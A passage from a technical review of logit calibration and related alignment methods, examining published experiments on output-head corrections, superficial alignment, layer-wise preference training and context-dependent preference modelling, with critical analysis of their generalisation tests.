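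The breakdown by topic deserves less weight. It covers the five topics on which Llama did worst, and the reported F1 gains are exactly 0.3000, 0.2800, 0.2000, 0.1800 and 0.1100. Scores measured to four decimal places would almost never differ by whole hundredths on all five topics.

The method is meant to imitate a particular annotator, but the experiment fitted the dataset's own labels. It did not compare two annotators who disagree about the same tweet, which would have been a small preference reversal, or test new scenarios, a new domain or a new format. A harder test would be easy to run by fitting one correction on eleven of the twelve topics and measuring its accuracy on the twelfth. The correction should carry over if "left" and "right" lie along similar directions for topics such as migration and military force.

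### Survey answers on an unseen survey

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on a new domain. Fifteen language models predicted how a population's answers to a survey question would be distributed. The data came from three surveys: the Wellcome Global Monitor on science and health, OpinionQA on American public opinion, and the World Values Survey. The models made their predictions in three ways: stating the percentages outright, answering the same question several times, or answering several paraphrases of it.

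A regression then corrected each predicted share separately. In the researchers' example, a model predicts shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for four answers, while the true shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. The regression learns from these four pairs of numbers, and the corrected shares are then rescaled to add up to one. Its only input is the predicted share, not the question or the hidden state, so it must give the same value to both answers predicted at 0.2, although their true shares are 0.5 and 0.1. The best compromise is about 0.3.

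Agreement with people scores 100 when the two distributions match and 0 when they lie at opposite ends of the answer scale. To test generalisation, Kambhatla and colleagues fitted the regressions on two surveys and applied them to the third. They counted each combination of model, prompt and way of asking as one setting. Agreement improved in 85.5 per cent of settings on the Wellcome survey, 90.6 per cent on the World Values Survey and 92.8 per cent on OpinionQA. The averages below combine the reported means for the six combinations of prompt and way of asking.

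| Survey | No correction | Fitted on the other two surveys | Fitted on the same survey | Probable score of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| OpinionQA | 77.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| World Values Survey | 66.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The correction appears to transfer very well, keeping about three quarters of its benefit on the World Values Survey and nearly all of it on the other two. It does slightly better on OpinionQA when the survey is unfamiliar, but this is probably noise, because the figures for familiar surveys come from a tenth of the questions, about four here.

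The last column makes the result much less impressive, though this is an inference from a pattern in the scores. When the regressions were fitted and tested on the World Values Survey with paraphrased questions, ten of the fifteen models scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their scores had ranged from 42.9 to 80.3 before. Such different predictions can hardly end up with the same score unless the regression ignores them. A regression that ignores its input gives every answer the same share, which rescaling turns into an even split. The scores 81.8 and 88.4 recur in the same way on the other surveys.

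If this reading is right, predicting an even split on every question would have matched the transferred correction on OpinionQA and beaten it on the World Values Survey. The correction did better than an even split only on the Wellcome survey, by about 2 points. This reading would also explain why between one and ten examples were usually enough to fit the regression, since learning to predict close to an even split takes little data. Kambhatla and colleagues themselves mention over-smoothing as a risk of correcting each answer separately.

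Hedging improves the predictions of a model that is confidently wrong, but it makes nearly correct predictions worse. When asked to state percentages, Claude 3.5 already scored 89.3 on the Wellcome survey and 91.7 on OpinionQA. Corrections fitted on other surveys lowered these scores to 86.5 and 89.2. A developer who checked only the average over all settings would have missed this drop in one of the best predictors.

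The version closest to logit calibration took the answer probabilities directly from four Llama models. With no demographic details in the prompt, correction raised average agreement on each unseen survey, from 78.7 to 83.5 on Wellcome, from 81.3 to 87.6 on OpinionQA and from 64.1 to 76.6 on the World Values Survey. The smallest model's agreement again fell where it had started high, from 88.3 to 85.2 on OpinionQA.

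The survey correction passed a test on a new domain, but a correction with no information about opinions could also pass it. It was not tested on a new format, because each regression was used for only one way of asking. PALC's module can do more than these regressions because it takes the hidden state as input. It should therefore have to beat a simple baseline of the same kind on new data, such as a fixed bias or a change of temperature.

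### Plugin: a correction at every token

The political and survey corrections each deal with a single answer. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, correct every token of a text. Their method, Plugin, is for developers who cannot change a commercial model's weights but could, if its owner allowed it, see the probabilities of its next tokens. A small language model reads the same text and produces its own probabilities r. Plugin multiplies them by the large model's probabilities b and rescales:

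p_i = b_i r_i / Σ_j b_j r_j

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the formula for logit calibration with γ = 1 and m = log r. The Residual Aligner has a similar design, with a small trained model that corrects a large frozen one. Unlike PALC's module, Plugin's small model does not depend on the frozen model's hidden state and is trained only on examples of the desired text. Without rejected responses, it does not learn what people would like less.

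Hiranandani and colleagues justify the method by treating the large model as if it had learned from a noisy copy of the desired text, in which some tokens had changed into others. Undoing the noise would require a table of the probability that each token changes into each other token. With 100,000 tokens, the table has 10 billion entries, so they keep only its diagonal, which holds the probability that each token stays the same. But each row must sum to one, so a diagonal table would have only ones on its diagonal and change nothing. Plugin therefore works as a flexible reweighting of tokens, and the noise model does little to explain why it works.

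They also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the gap between the correction's average loss and the best achievable loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training tokens. The proof only covers text from the same process that produced the training data, so it does not guarantee the same result in a new domain.

The experiments used four tasks: restaurant descriptions (E2E), short texts based on facts (WebNLG), sentences built from given words (CommonGen), and Adidas product descriptions. The table shows results for a frozen LLaMA-3.1-8B. BLEU measures how much a text's word sequences overlap with those of human reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

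| Task | Frozen model | Small model alone | Weighted average of the two | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 32.3 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 36.9 |
| WebNLG | 14.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 25.4 |
| CommonGen | 6.4 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 26.7 |
| Adidas | 1.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 |

On WebNLG and CommonGen, Plugin did much better than either model alone, so the two contributed different things, presumably the style of the task from the small model and general competence from the large one. On the Adidas texts, Plugin's lead over the small model was within the variation between training runs. A weak frozen model can even lower the score. With GPT2-M on E2E, Plugin scored 18.6 while the small model alone scored 23.8, although Plugin did better on some other measures.

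These scores are for complete texts that the corrected model wrote itself, so the correction still helped when it was applied to text it had already influenced. That is encouraging for PALC, which is used in the same way. But the texts are short and close to a reference, whereas a helpful reply to an open question can take many forms, and BLEU does not measure whether people prefer the result.

Hiranandani and colleagues fitted Plugin on each dataset's validation examples and tested it on the test examples, so this comparison did not test it on unfamiliar data. They created a distribution shift in WebNLG by restricting the training part to infrastructure while the validation and test parts described people. But they set the training part aside in the main comparison, so they both fitted and tested Plugin on descriptions of people. A new-domain test would involve fitting Plugin on infrastructure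 and testing it on people.

### How strongly a correction should intervene

The table for Plugin also compares multiplying and averaging as ways to combine a correction with the frozen model. Multiplying usually keeps a token unlikely if either model gives it almost no probability, while averaging lets a small model insert words that the large model rates as almost impossible. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the large model and 90 per cent under the small one, and there is only one alternative. Multiplying and rescaling gives the token a probability of 0.9 per cent, but a simple average gives it 45 per cent.

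A third option is to add a correction directly to the probabilities, as the method CORAL does. Adding 0.2 has about the same effect on a token whether its probability started at one in a million or one in ten, while a correction in logits would have to be far larger for the rarer token. An additive correction is therefore good at raising correct answers to which the frozen model gives too little probability, which is useful when the candidates are a few plausible answers to one question. It is dangerous with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, nearly all of which are wrong at any given step, because it can raise wrong tokens just as easily.

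One measure of how much a correction interferes is how often it overrides the frozen model by changing the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "cheap" a probability of 0.6 and "affordable" 0.3. Their logits differ by log 2, or about 0.69, so a correction makes "affordable" the more probable of the two only if it raises its logit by more than that relative to the logit of "cheap". A correction that overrides 5 per cent of tokens does so about five times in a 100-token response, and each time the rest of the response continues from a different word.

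Under greedy decoding, a correction that never overrides the frozen model's top token has no effect, while one that overrides it constantly loses the model's competence because a small module is choosing the tokens. Quality should therefore be highest somewhere in between. PALC's results fit this pattern, since its win rate held steady at moderate scaling factors and collapsed at the highest. Lee and In varied the correction's strength, though, which only indirectly determines how often it overrides the model.

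*BlendIn* (June 2026) addresses excessive intervention. It examines how often guidance overrides the base model, and it blends the guided distribution with the base model's own. The two basic ways to blend distributions limit the correction differently. One is to average the logits. If the frozen model's logits are l and the calibrated model's are l + m, a blend with weight α on the calibrated model gives l + αm. This is logit calibration with γ = α, so PALC's users can already do it.

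The other way averages the probabilities, which gives (1 − α)b + αq, where q is the guided distribution. No token's probability can change by more than α, however large the correction. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and a faulty module adds 40 to its logit, setting γ to 0.2 reduces the correction to 8, which still raises its probability to 75 per cent. Averaging with α = 0.2 raises it to only 20 per cent.

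Averaging also protects the frozen model's confident choices. With α = 0.25, guidance cannot override the top token if its probability exceeds that of every other token by more than 1/3. This would be useful on unfamiliar prompts, where a module is most likely to be wrong and the developer cannot know by how much. But the frozen model can also be confident in a token that people would not want, and a correction with this limit could not replace it.

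In Hiranandani and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Plugin had a higher BLEU score than averaging on all four tasks. This does not show which rule is better for preferences. Plugin's small model was trained in combination with the large one, so its training could focus on the large model's errors. All the tests also used familiar data, where a cap on the correction helps least, so averaging might still do better on new prompts.

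### From one answer to a whole response

The experiments can be sorted by what the correction acts on and by the hardest test it faced.

| Correction | Learned from | Acts on | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALC | Preference pairs | Every token | Random split of one dataset |
| Political labels (Xia and colleagues) | Labelled tweets | One answer | Same dataset |
| Survey answers (Kambhatla and colleagues) | Human answer shares | One distribution of answers | New domain |
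| Plugin (Hiranandani and colleagues) | Example texts | Every token | Test split of the same dataset |

The only correction tested on a new domain acts on a single answer, while the two that act on every token were tested only on familiar data. How far the new-domain result applies to PALC depends on how choosing one answer differs from writing a response.

One difference is that Xia and colleagues' correction has fewer quantities to adjust than PALC. It acts on three logits, and because only the differences between logits matter, that leaves two quantities. Its two parameters, s and g, can produce half of all possible adjustments, since g is always positive. PALC has to adjust 32,000 logits through 256 numbers. A single-answer correction can therefore succeed in cases where a bottleneck would be too narrow.

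The training signal is also clearer than a preference between two long responses, because each tweet's correct label shows exactly which logit was too low. A correction that learns political stance from labels might not learn it from comparisons of whole essays.

The third difference is repetition. A single-answer task ends after one choice, but a language model has to continue from each token it chooses, so small effects on single choices can grow, whether they help or harm. Suppose a good response depends on five choices. If the frozen model makes each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, it gets all five right in 33 per cent of responses. A correction that raises the rate per choice to 90 per cent raises this to 59 per cent. If the correction instead lowers the rate to 75 per cent on new prompts, only 24 per cent of responses are right. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent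 and that the model cannot repair a mistake, although real responses often allow repairs.

Because of these differences, single-answer experiments are better at predicting when the module will fail than when it will work. If a direction in the hidden state separated good answers from bad ones on one topic but not on another, a module that used the same direction at every token would probably fail on the second topic too. Success on both topics would only show that the hidden state contains the information in a usable form. The module would still have to learn to find it from preference pairs, pass it through the bottleneck and apply it at the right tokens.

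The inference is strongest where one early token determines most of the response. A model that begins with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse, so the choice between refusing and helping is close to a classification. The inference is weakest for qualities that depend on many tokens, such as clear structure or consistent tone.

Researchers could measure where PALC falls between these cases by applying its module only to the first few tokens of each response and letting the frozen model generate the rest. If correcting five tokens produced most of the gain in win rate, the module would be acting largely as a classifier, and tests on single answers from new domains would take little compute and be a fairly good guide to its robustness. If the gain grew steadily with the number of corrected tokens, testing robustness would require complete responses to unfamiliar prompts. Running the same comparison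 on a second preference dataset would also show whether any loss on new prompts comes from a wrong opening or accumulates over the response.

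## Measurement: how much of alignment an output layer alone can carry

Another way to judge logit calibration is to estimate the most it could achieve. The test starts with the version of a model from before ordinary alignment training and changes only its output head to imitate the aligned version as closely as possible. The closest match it can reach is roughly the best result to expect from a correction at the output.

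### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Interest in this measurement comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Its evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later supporting work, including comparisons of the most probable tokens in base and chat models, and concludes that much of the difference between these models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. It also argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

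The hypothesis matters for robustness because every conversation needs a suitable format, whatever its topic. If alignment were mostly format, a correction at the output could supply most of it and would have a good chance of working on new topics.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that the evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, because a simple method that aligns a model to some degree doesn't show how much of alignment is simple. They therefore set out to measure that share.

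### Training only the output head

They kept all the layers of a base model fixed and trained a change ΔW to its output head:

l′ = (W_out + ΔW) h = l + ΔW h

This is logit calibration with m = ΔW h, without a bottleneck or a ReLU. For LLaMA2-7B, ΔW has 131 million entries, about 14 times as many as PALC's module.

Chen and colleagues trained ΔW by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. The base model and the aligned model read the same text, and training adjusted ΔW to reduce the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. They avoided ordinary fine-tuning because outside data could have taught the head things that the aligned model did not know. They call what the head can learn this way superficial knowledge, because the layers that relate tokens to one another stay the same, and they call the rest deep knowledge.

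The table gives results for the base model, the base model with the new head, and the aligned model, in that order. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

| Model | GSM8K (% correct) | TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | AdvBench (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 | 66 / 0 / 0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 | 80 / 0 / 0 |
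| Mistral-7B | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 | 92 / 12 / 6 |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 | 29 / 0 / 0 |

On a fourth test, Toxigen, the four models started with toxicity scores between 0.77 and 0.86, and both the new head and full alignment reduced all of them to zero.

For the two LLaMA2 models together, the new head accounted for 58 per cent of the improvement on GSM8K and 78 per cent of that on TruthfulQA. The share varies between models, from 25 to 62 per cent on GSM8K and from 67 to 94 per cent on TruthfulQA. Some of this variation is noise, because the TruthfulQA and AdvBench tests had only 100 questions each. On TruthfulQA, the 2-point gap between head-only and full alignment for the 7B model is too small to be meaningful, and even the 16-point gap for the 13B model is barely larger than the margin of error. The gaps on GSM8K are real, because that test had 1,319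 problems.

The zeros on AdvBench are also limited evidence, because a model that gave harmful responses 3 per cent of the time could still give none in 100 requests. A model that refused everything would also score zero. If the same head was used for all the tests, the gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are evidence against blanket refusal, but the head might still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer would want to test this separately, since a head that reacts to alarming words would probably refuse legitimate questions in a hospital or a chemistry class.

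### The opening of the response

Chen and colleagues then compared the models token by token on 100 test samples. The base and aligned models differed most in about the first ten tokens of the response. The new head brought the KL divergence close to zero at those positions but removed less of the difference at later ones.

Suppose the aligned model starts its answer to a maths question with "To" 90 per cent of the time and the base model 5 per cent of the time. Adding 5.1 to the base model's logit for "To" removes the difference, and the same correction works for almost any maths question. By the middle of the answer, the right correction depends on the problem, so the head has to compute it from the hidden state.

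Later tokens may still account for more of alignment than the early ones, because divergences add up along a response. If the divergence were 2 at each of the first ten tokens and 0.1 at each of the next 300, the early tokens would contribute 20 and the later ones 30.

The early tokens can still have a large effect on what follows. In Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the correction was a single vector added to the last layer's hidden state, which amounts to nearly the same bias on the logits at every step. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks rose from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent, about half of the way to the 43.8 per cent that full training reached. (The starting figure is low partly because the researchers sampled tokens at random. Always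 choosing the most probable token gave 24.8 per cent with no vector at all.)

Most of the vector's effect came from making "To" more likely as the first word. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it mainly made "Step" more likely as the opening. Appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most probable token. They suggest that the vector did worse because it cannot act on the first token alone and so disturbs the later ones.

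These experiments concern maths rather than preferences, but they show how a correction can produce a large gain through one habit, starting answers with the same words. The gain will transfer to contexts where a good answer can start that way. It is at risk where the answer has to start differently, for example when a program expects a fixed data format or the user writes in French. PALC's module can in principle distinguish these cases, because its correction depends on h.

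### The right steps and the wrong sum

An example from GSM8K shows what the new head could and could not do. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new head, the model worked through the purchase item by item, as the aligned model did, and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but it gave the total as $894 instead of $694.

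For the first digit of the total, the base model's top-ranked token was 8, while the aligned model's was 6. The head could correct the digit only if the hidden state contained usable information that the sum was 694, and evidently it did not. The aligned model produced the right digit because of changes in the layers below the head.

In another problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model with the new head set out its reasoning neatly and in the right form, but it multiplied 60 by 3 only once and got 180 metres instead of 540.

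In these examples, a change of style can raise accuracy because writing out the steps breaks a problem into parts that the frozen model can already solve. In new contexts, an output correction should therefore work best where the frozen model has the relevant ability but does not use it by default, and worst where a good response depends on combining pieces of the context that the frozen layers have not combined. For example, suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a pasta recipe ten messages later. A correction can make the reply friendlier and better organised, but it can keep the reply from suggesting pesto only if the hidden state already links the allergy to the ingredients.

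### Why PALC should fall short of these figures

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from GSM8K, 1,000 from Toxigen, 421 from AdvBench and 717 from TruthfulQA, held out 5 per cent for validation, and trained the head on the rest. They tested it on other questions from the same four datasets, so their results, like PALC's, come from familiar kinds of prompt.

This also weakens a comparison in the paper. The new head did better than two other simple methods: fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and Urial, which puts a few model answers in the prompt. On the 7B model, these methods scored 42 and 41 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 66 for the new head. Fine-tuning on LIMA also raised the rate of harmful responses from 66 to 84 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method captures superficial knowledge more thoroughly. But unlike the head's training data, the LIMA and Urial examples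 did not come from the four test datasets, so part of the head's advantage may be familiarity with those datasets. Training the head on three of the datasets and testing it on the fourth would separate the two explanations.

The head also received a more detailed training signal than preference data provides. At every token, the aligned model supplied a target probability for each of 32,000 candidates, whereas a preference pair only ranks two complete responses. The aligned model had already undergone extensive preference training, so the experiment shows that a head can store much of the result of that training, which is easier than learning it from the original judgements.

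Size is a third difference. ΔW can have a rank of up to 4,096, while PALC's correction has at most 256 dimensions. One could test whether this matters with little compute by keeping only the 256 strongest directions of a trained ΔW and repeating the benchmarks. If the scores stayed about the same, PALC's weaker results would have more to do with its training data than with its bottleneck.

Finally, Chen and colleagues began with models straight from pretraining, which often don't answer like assistants. PALC's frozen model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and had presumably learned the format, so PALC could not gain the part of alignment that a head captures most easily.

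### Moving a correction to a larger model

If superficial knowledge is mostly style, a correction learned on one model might suit another. ΔW itself cannot move from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-13B, because the hidden states of the two models have different lengths. Their vocabularies are the same, however, so Chen and colleagues trained a version that takes the base model's logits as its input:

m = W_trans · topk(l)

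The topk function keeps the k largest logits and sets the others to zero. A larger k gives the correction more information, but the small logits are noisy and differ between models. In a test on Toxigen, predictions on the 13B model got worse once k exceeded about 500.

When added to the 13B base model, a correction trained on the 7B models raised accuracy on GSM8K from 6.6 to 16.8 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for a head trained on the 13B model itself. On TruthfulQA both corrections reached 55 per cent, and harmful responses to AdvBench fell from 80 per cent to zero. The transferred correction kept about two thirds of the gain in maths and all of the gain on the other two tests. The module is large, however, because a matrix from 32,000 logits to 32,000 logits has about a billion entries.

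The same kind of correction also reduced harmful responses after later fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals even when the new data look harmless. In one such case, fine-tuning raised the 7B chat model's share of harmful responses from 0 to 96 per cent. Adding the stored correction brought the share down to 8 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only one point. Urial's prompt left the share of harmful responses at 93 per cent. After milder fine-tuning had raised the share to 20 per cent, the correction reduced it to 5 per cent.

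Both experiments applied the correction to logits from a model it was not trained on, which is a distribution shift in its input, but the prompts came from the same datasets as before. The rule that transferred was roughly "when the model is about to write this, make it write that". Such a rule may also work on a new topic, as long as the frozen model's uncorrected predictions are similar there.

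Transfer between related models can fail too. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors at every layer and moved them between versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors from the base version gave the instruction-tuned version 55 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the maths version made it worse. These vectors change activations, so the result applies to logit corrections only by analogy.

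PALC's module reads the hidden state, so developers would have to retrain it for each model. A module that read the largest logits could be portable, but it would lose any information about the context in the hidden state that is hard to recover from the logits.

### Preference training in earlier layers

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* reports that the layers just below the output head are a poor place for preference training, even though a new head can do so much. The experiment applied DPO to only the first or last layers of a fine-tuned chat model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates against reference answers, and MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations out of ten.

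| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Last | 4.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Last three | 4.1 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| First | 14.9 | 24.8 | 7.4 |
| First three | 16.4 | 25.3 | 7.4 |
| All | 20.2 | 26.2 | 7.5 |

Training the first layer alone achieved nearly all of the full gain on Arena-Hard, while training only the last achieved about a fifth of it and lowered the MT-Bench score. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper used one learning rate for all the partial versions, which may have suited the early layers better. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) contains the same figures for the 8B model, so it is not independent confirmation.

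A more careful study, *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025), found that the best layers to train are in the middle. It applied DPO to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset behind PALC, attaching LoRA to a different block of neighbouring layers in each run and repeating every run with three random seeds. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, and falls as the model learns. Training the first nine layers of Qwen2.5-7B gave a loss of 0.692 on held-out pairs, while training middle layers gave 0.675. For Llama-3.1-8B, training layers 6 to 16 gave 0.656, but training either of the two deepest blocks left the loss above 0.681.

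They also trained LoRA on all layers and then switched off parts of it. Keeping LoRA active only in the last third of the layers preserved 29 per cent of the improvement in loss for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama, compared with 76 and 65 per cent for the middle third. But lower loss did not reliably mean better responses. On Llama, two language-model judges preferred the version with parameters spread over all layers to the one with the same number concentrated in the middle.

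In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states from an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and found the same concentration in the middle layers as the LessWrong post *alignment may be localized*. The evidence is weak because it comes from 80 preference pairs and the two models differ by all of post-training, not just preference training. A regression found only layer 8 informative, but its coefficient was negative, so larger changes in that layer went with smaller gains.

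The studies disagree about the first layers but agree that training late layers on preference pairs brings little improvement. None of them trained the output head, so they don't directly contradict the head-only results. Both sets of results could hold if a head can learn a good deal of alignment from a teacher's token-by-token targets, while training on preference pairs mostly reinforces changes that depend on processing in earlier layers. PALC's starting model and data resemble those of the preference-pair studies, which fits its modest win rate.

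Changes made early in the network still have an advantage in new contexts because later layers can relate them to the rest of the conversation, though those layers may not do so correctly when the conversation is unfamiliar.

### A correction learned from single questions

*Adding Alignment Control* includes a small test of exactly that. Its method runs the model with and without a new first layer and combines the two sets of logits:

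l′ = l + λ(l_aligned − l)

The factor λ plays the same role as γ in logit calibration. The preference data contained only single-turn exchanges, so the second turn of a conversation was a new context. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results as λ increased.

| λ | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
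| 1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

On the first turn, a stronger correction was always better. On the second turn, the correction helped at half strength but did harm at full strength and above. In maths, it did harm at every strength. A developer who tuned λ only on first turns would have chosen λ = 2, the worst setting for the other two columns.

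The other three models, by contrast, all scored higher on the second turn at λ = 1 than without the correction. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 57.0 to 60.7 per cent at λ = 1, before falling to 54.7 at λ = 2. The correction therefore does not always cause damage, but no one could have predicted from the first-turn scores which model it would harm.

One remedy was to lower the strength during the conversation. With λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second, Qwen's second-turn score was 7.71, higher than any in the table. PALC's users could vary γ in the same way, but they would need to know when a context is unfamiliar, and most signs of that are harder to detect than the number of turns.

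### Superficiality as the length of a program

Chen and colleagues' measure depends on a choice that others dispute, namely that knowledge is superficial if a linear head can express it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out linear heads. They define the complexity of a task at performance δ, given a model θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance using the model:

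C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The program includes everything that has to be added to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights, and its length is measured in bits. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so experiments give only upper limits.

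Some of the limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, most of it the script's own code, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6 per cent unaided. The best performance on instruction following took slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried training only the output head, on OLMo3-7B. The resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives on GSM8K and the other tasks. At 16 bits per entry, the ΔW for LLaMA2-7B comes to about 2.1 billion bits, and PALC's module to 148 million. OLMo3-7B came close to its best accuracy on GSM8K, 67.6 per cent, with about 5 million bits of adaptation. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the output layer is an inefficient place to store a correction. Although PALC's module is small relative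 to the model, it holds many more bits than adaptation seems to need.

Shortness has a known connection with robustness. If someone picks a program of b bits because it does well on n examples, then with 95 per cent confidence its accuracy on fresh examples is lower by at most

√((b ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

For 4,358 bits, about 150,000 examples guarantee a drop of no more than 10 points on fresh examples. The same guarantee for PALC's 148 million bits would take 5 billion examples. This doesn't mean PALC will fail, because large modules usually generalise much better than the guaranteed minimum. But the guarantee holds only if the fresh examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't cover new contexts, even for a very short program.

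The definition of complexity has the same restriction, because a task includes a particular distribution of prompts. When the prompts change, the task changes, and its shortest program may be quite different. For example, "Answer in plain words" is a short program that succeeds as long as most users are beginners.

After post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. This may be partly because the post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and the instruction-following test. Still, a long written instruction contains about 10,000 bits of information, so on a current model, a calibration module has to compete with a good prompt, which a developer can rewrite for a new context in minutes.

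By this measure, module size is also unlikely to be what prevents adaptation to context. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of user, and each kind prefers one of two styles, with no pattern to the preferences. Listing them all takes 1,000 bits, far fewer than 148 million. If a module failed to learn them, it would be because the training pairs did not show who was asking, or because the module could not read the kind of user from the hidden state.

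## Experiments: preferences and behaviour that change with context

Two people comparing the same pair of responses often agree only about 65 per cent of the time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, attribute much of this disagreement to missing information. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all circumstances. Few comparisons of responses are basic in this sense. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better etiquette advice on where the user lives.

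### Pairs in which the preference reverses

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to test whether models take such information into account. They contain over 20,000 combinations of a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. Each context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the response about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. Each context is either a scenario like these or a one-sentence criterion for what the response should contain.

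A model could score well on older data without using the context. On Preference Bench, which also supplies a context for each comparison, one 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 89.4 per cent of the time without the context and 91.5 per cent with it. On RPR, a model that ignores the context is right about 50 per cent of the time. When such a model is trained on RPR and scores the first response higher by d, each pair of opposite preferences adds −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) to the Bradley-Terry loss. This sum is smallest at d = 0, so favouring either response raises the loss. If 70 per cent of the preferences came from beginners and 30 per cent from experts, the model would learn to favour the beginners' answer.

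The table shows how often several models predicted the preference correctly. Multifaceted Bench is another team's dataset, in which the context is a system instruction.

| Model | RPR, no context (%) | RPR, criterion (%) | RPR, scenario (%) | Multifaceted Bench, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
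| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same, trained on reversals | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |

All the models used the context, but they did worse when they had to work out from a scenario what the user would value. Training on about 34,000 examples, most of them reversals, nearly removed this difference for the Mistral model. The model gained 21 points on RPR scenarios and 11 on Multifaceted Bench, which it had not trained on.

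The RPR test is fairly easy once the context is known. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data under instructions meant to avoid ambiguous cases, and human judges agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels they checked. Pitis and colleagues therefore also tested a more unusual context, which said to rate bad responses higher because the user wanted bad examples. A model that followed this instruction would almost never agree with the usual preference. On Preference Bench, the Mistral model agreed with it 50.5 per cent of the time before training on reversals and 29.3 per cent afterwards. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, the figure fell only from 64.8 to 51.8 per cent. A model can thus score 96 per cent on one set of contexts and still mostly fail to follow a plain instruction of another kind.

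*EVALUESTEER* (2025) later found similar limits. Describing a user's values or preferred style improved reward models' accuracy by about 12 per cent, but even the best setting stayed more than 25 per cent below the benchmark's ideal. All these models judge finished responses, and the Mistral model's training changed its weights, so the results apply to logit calibration only by analogy.

### When nobody records the context

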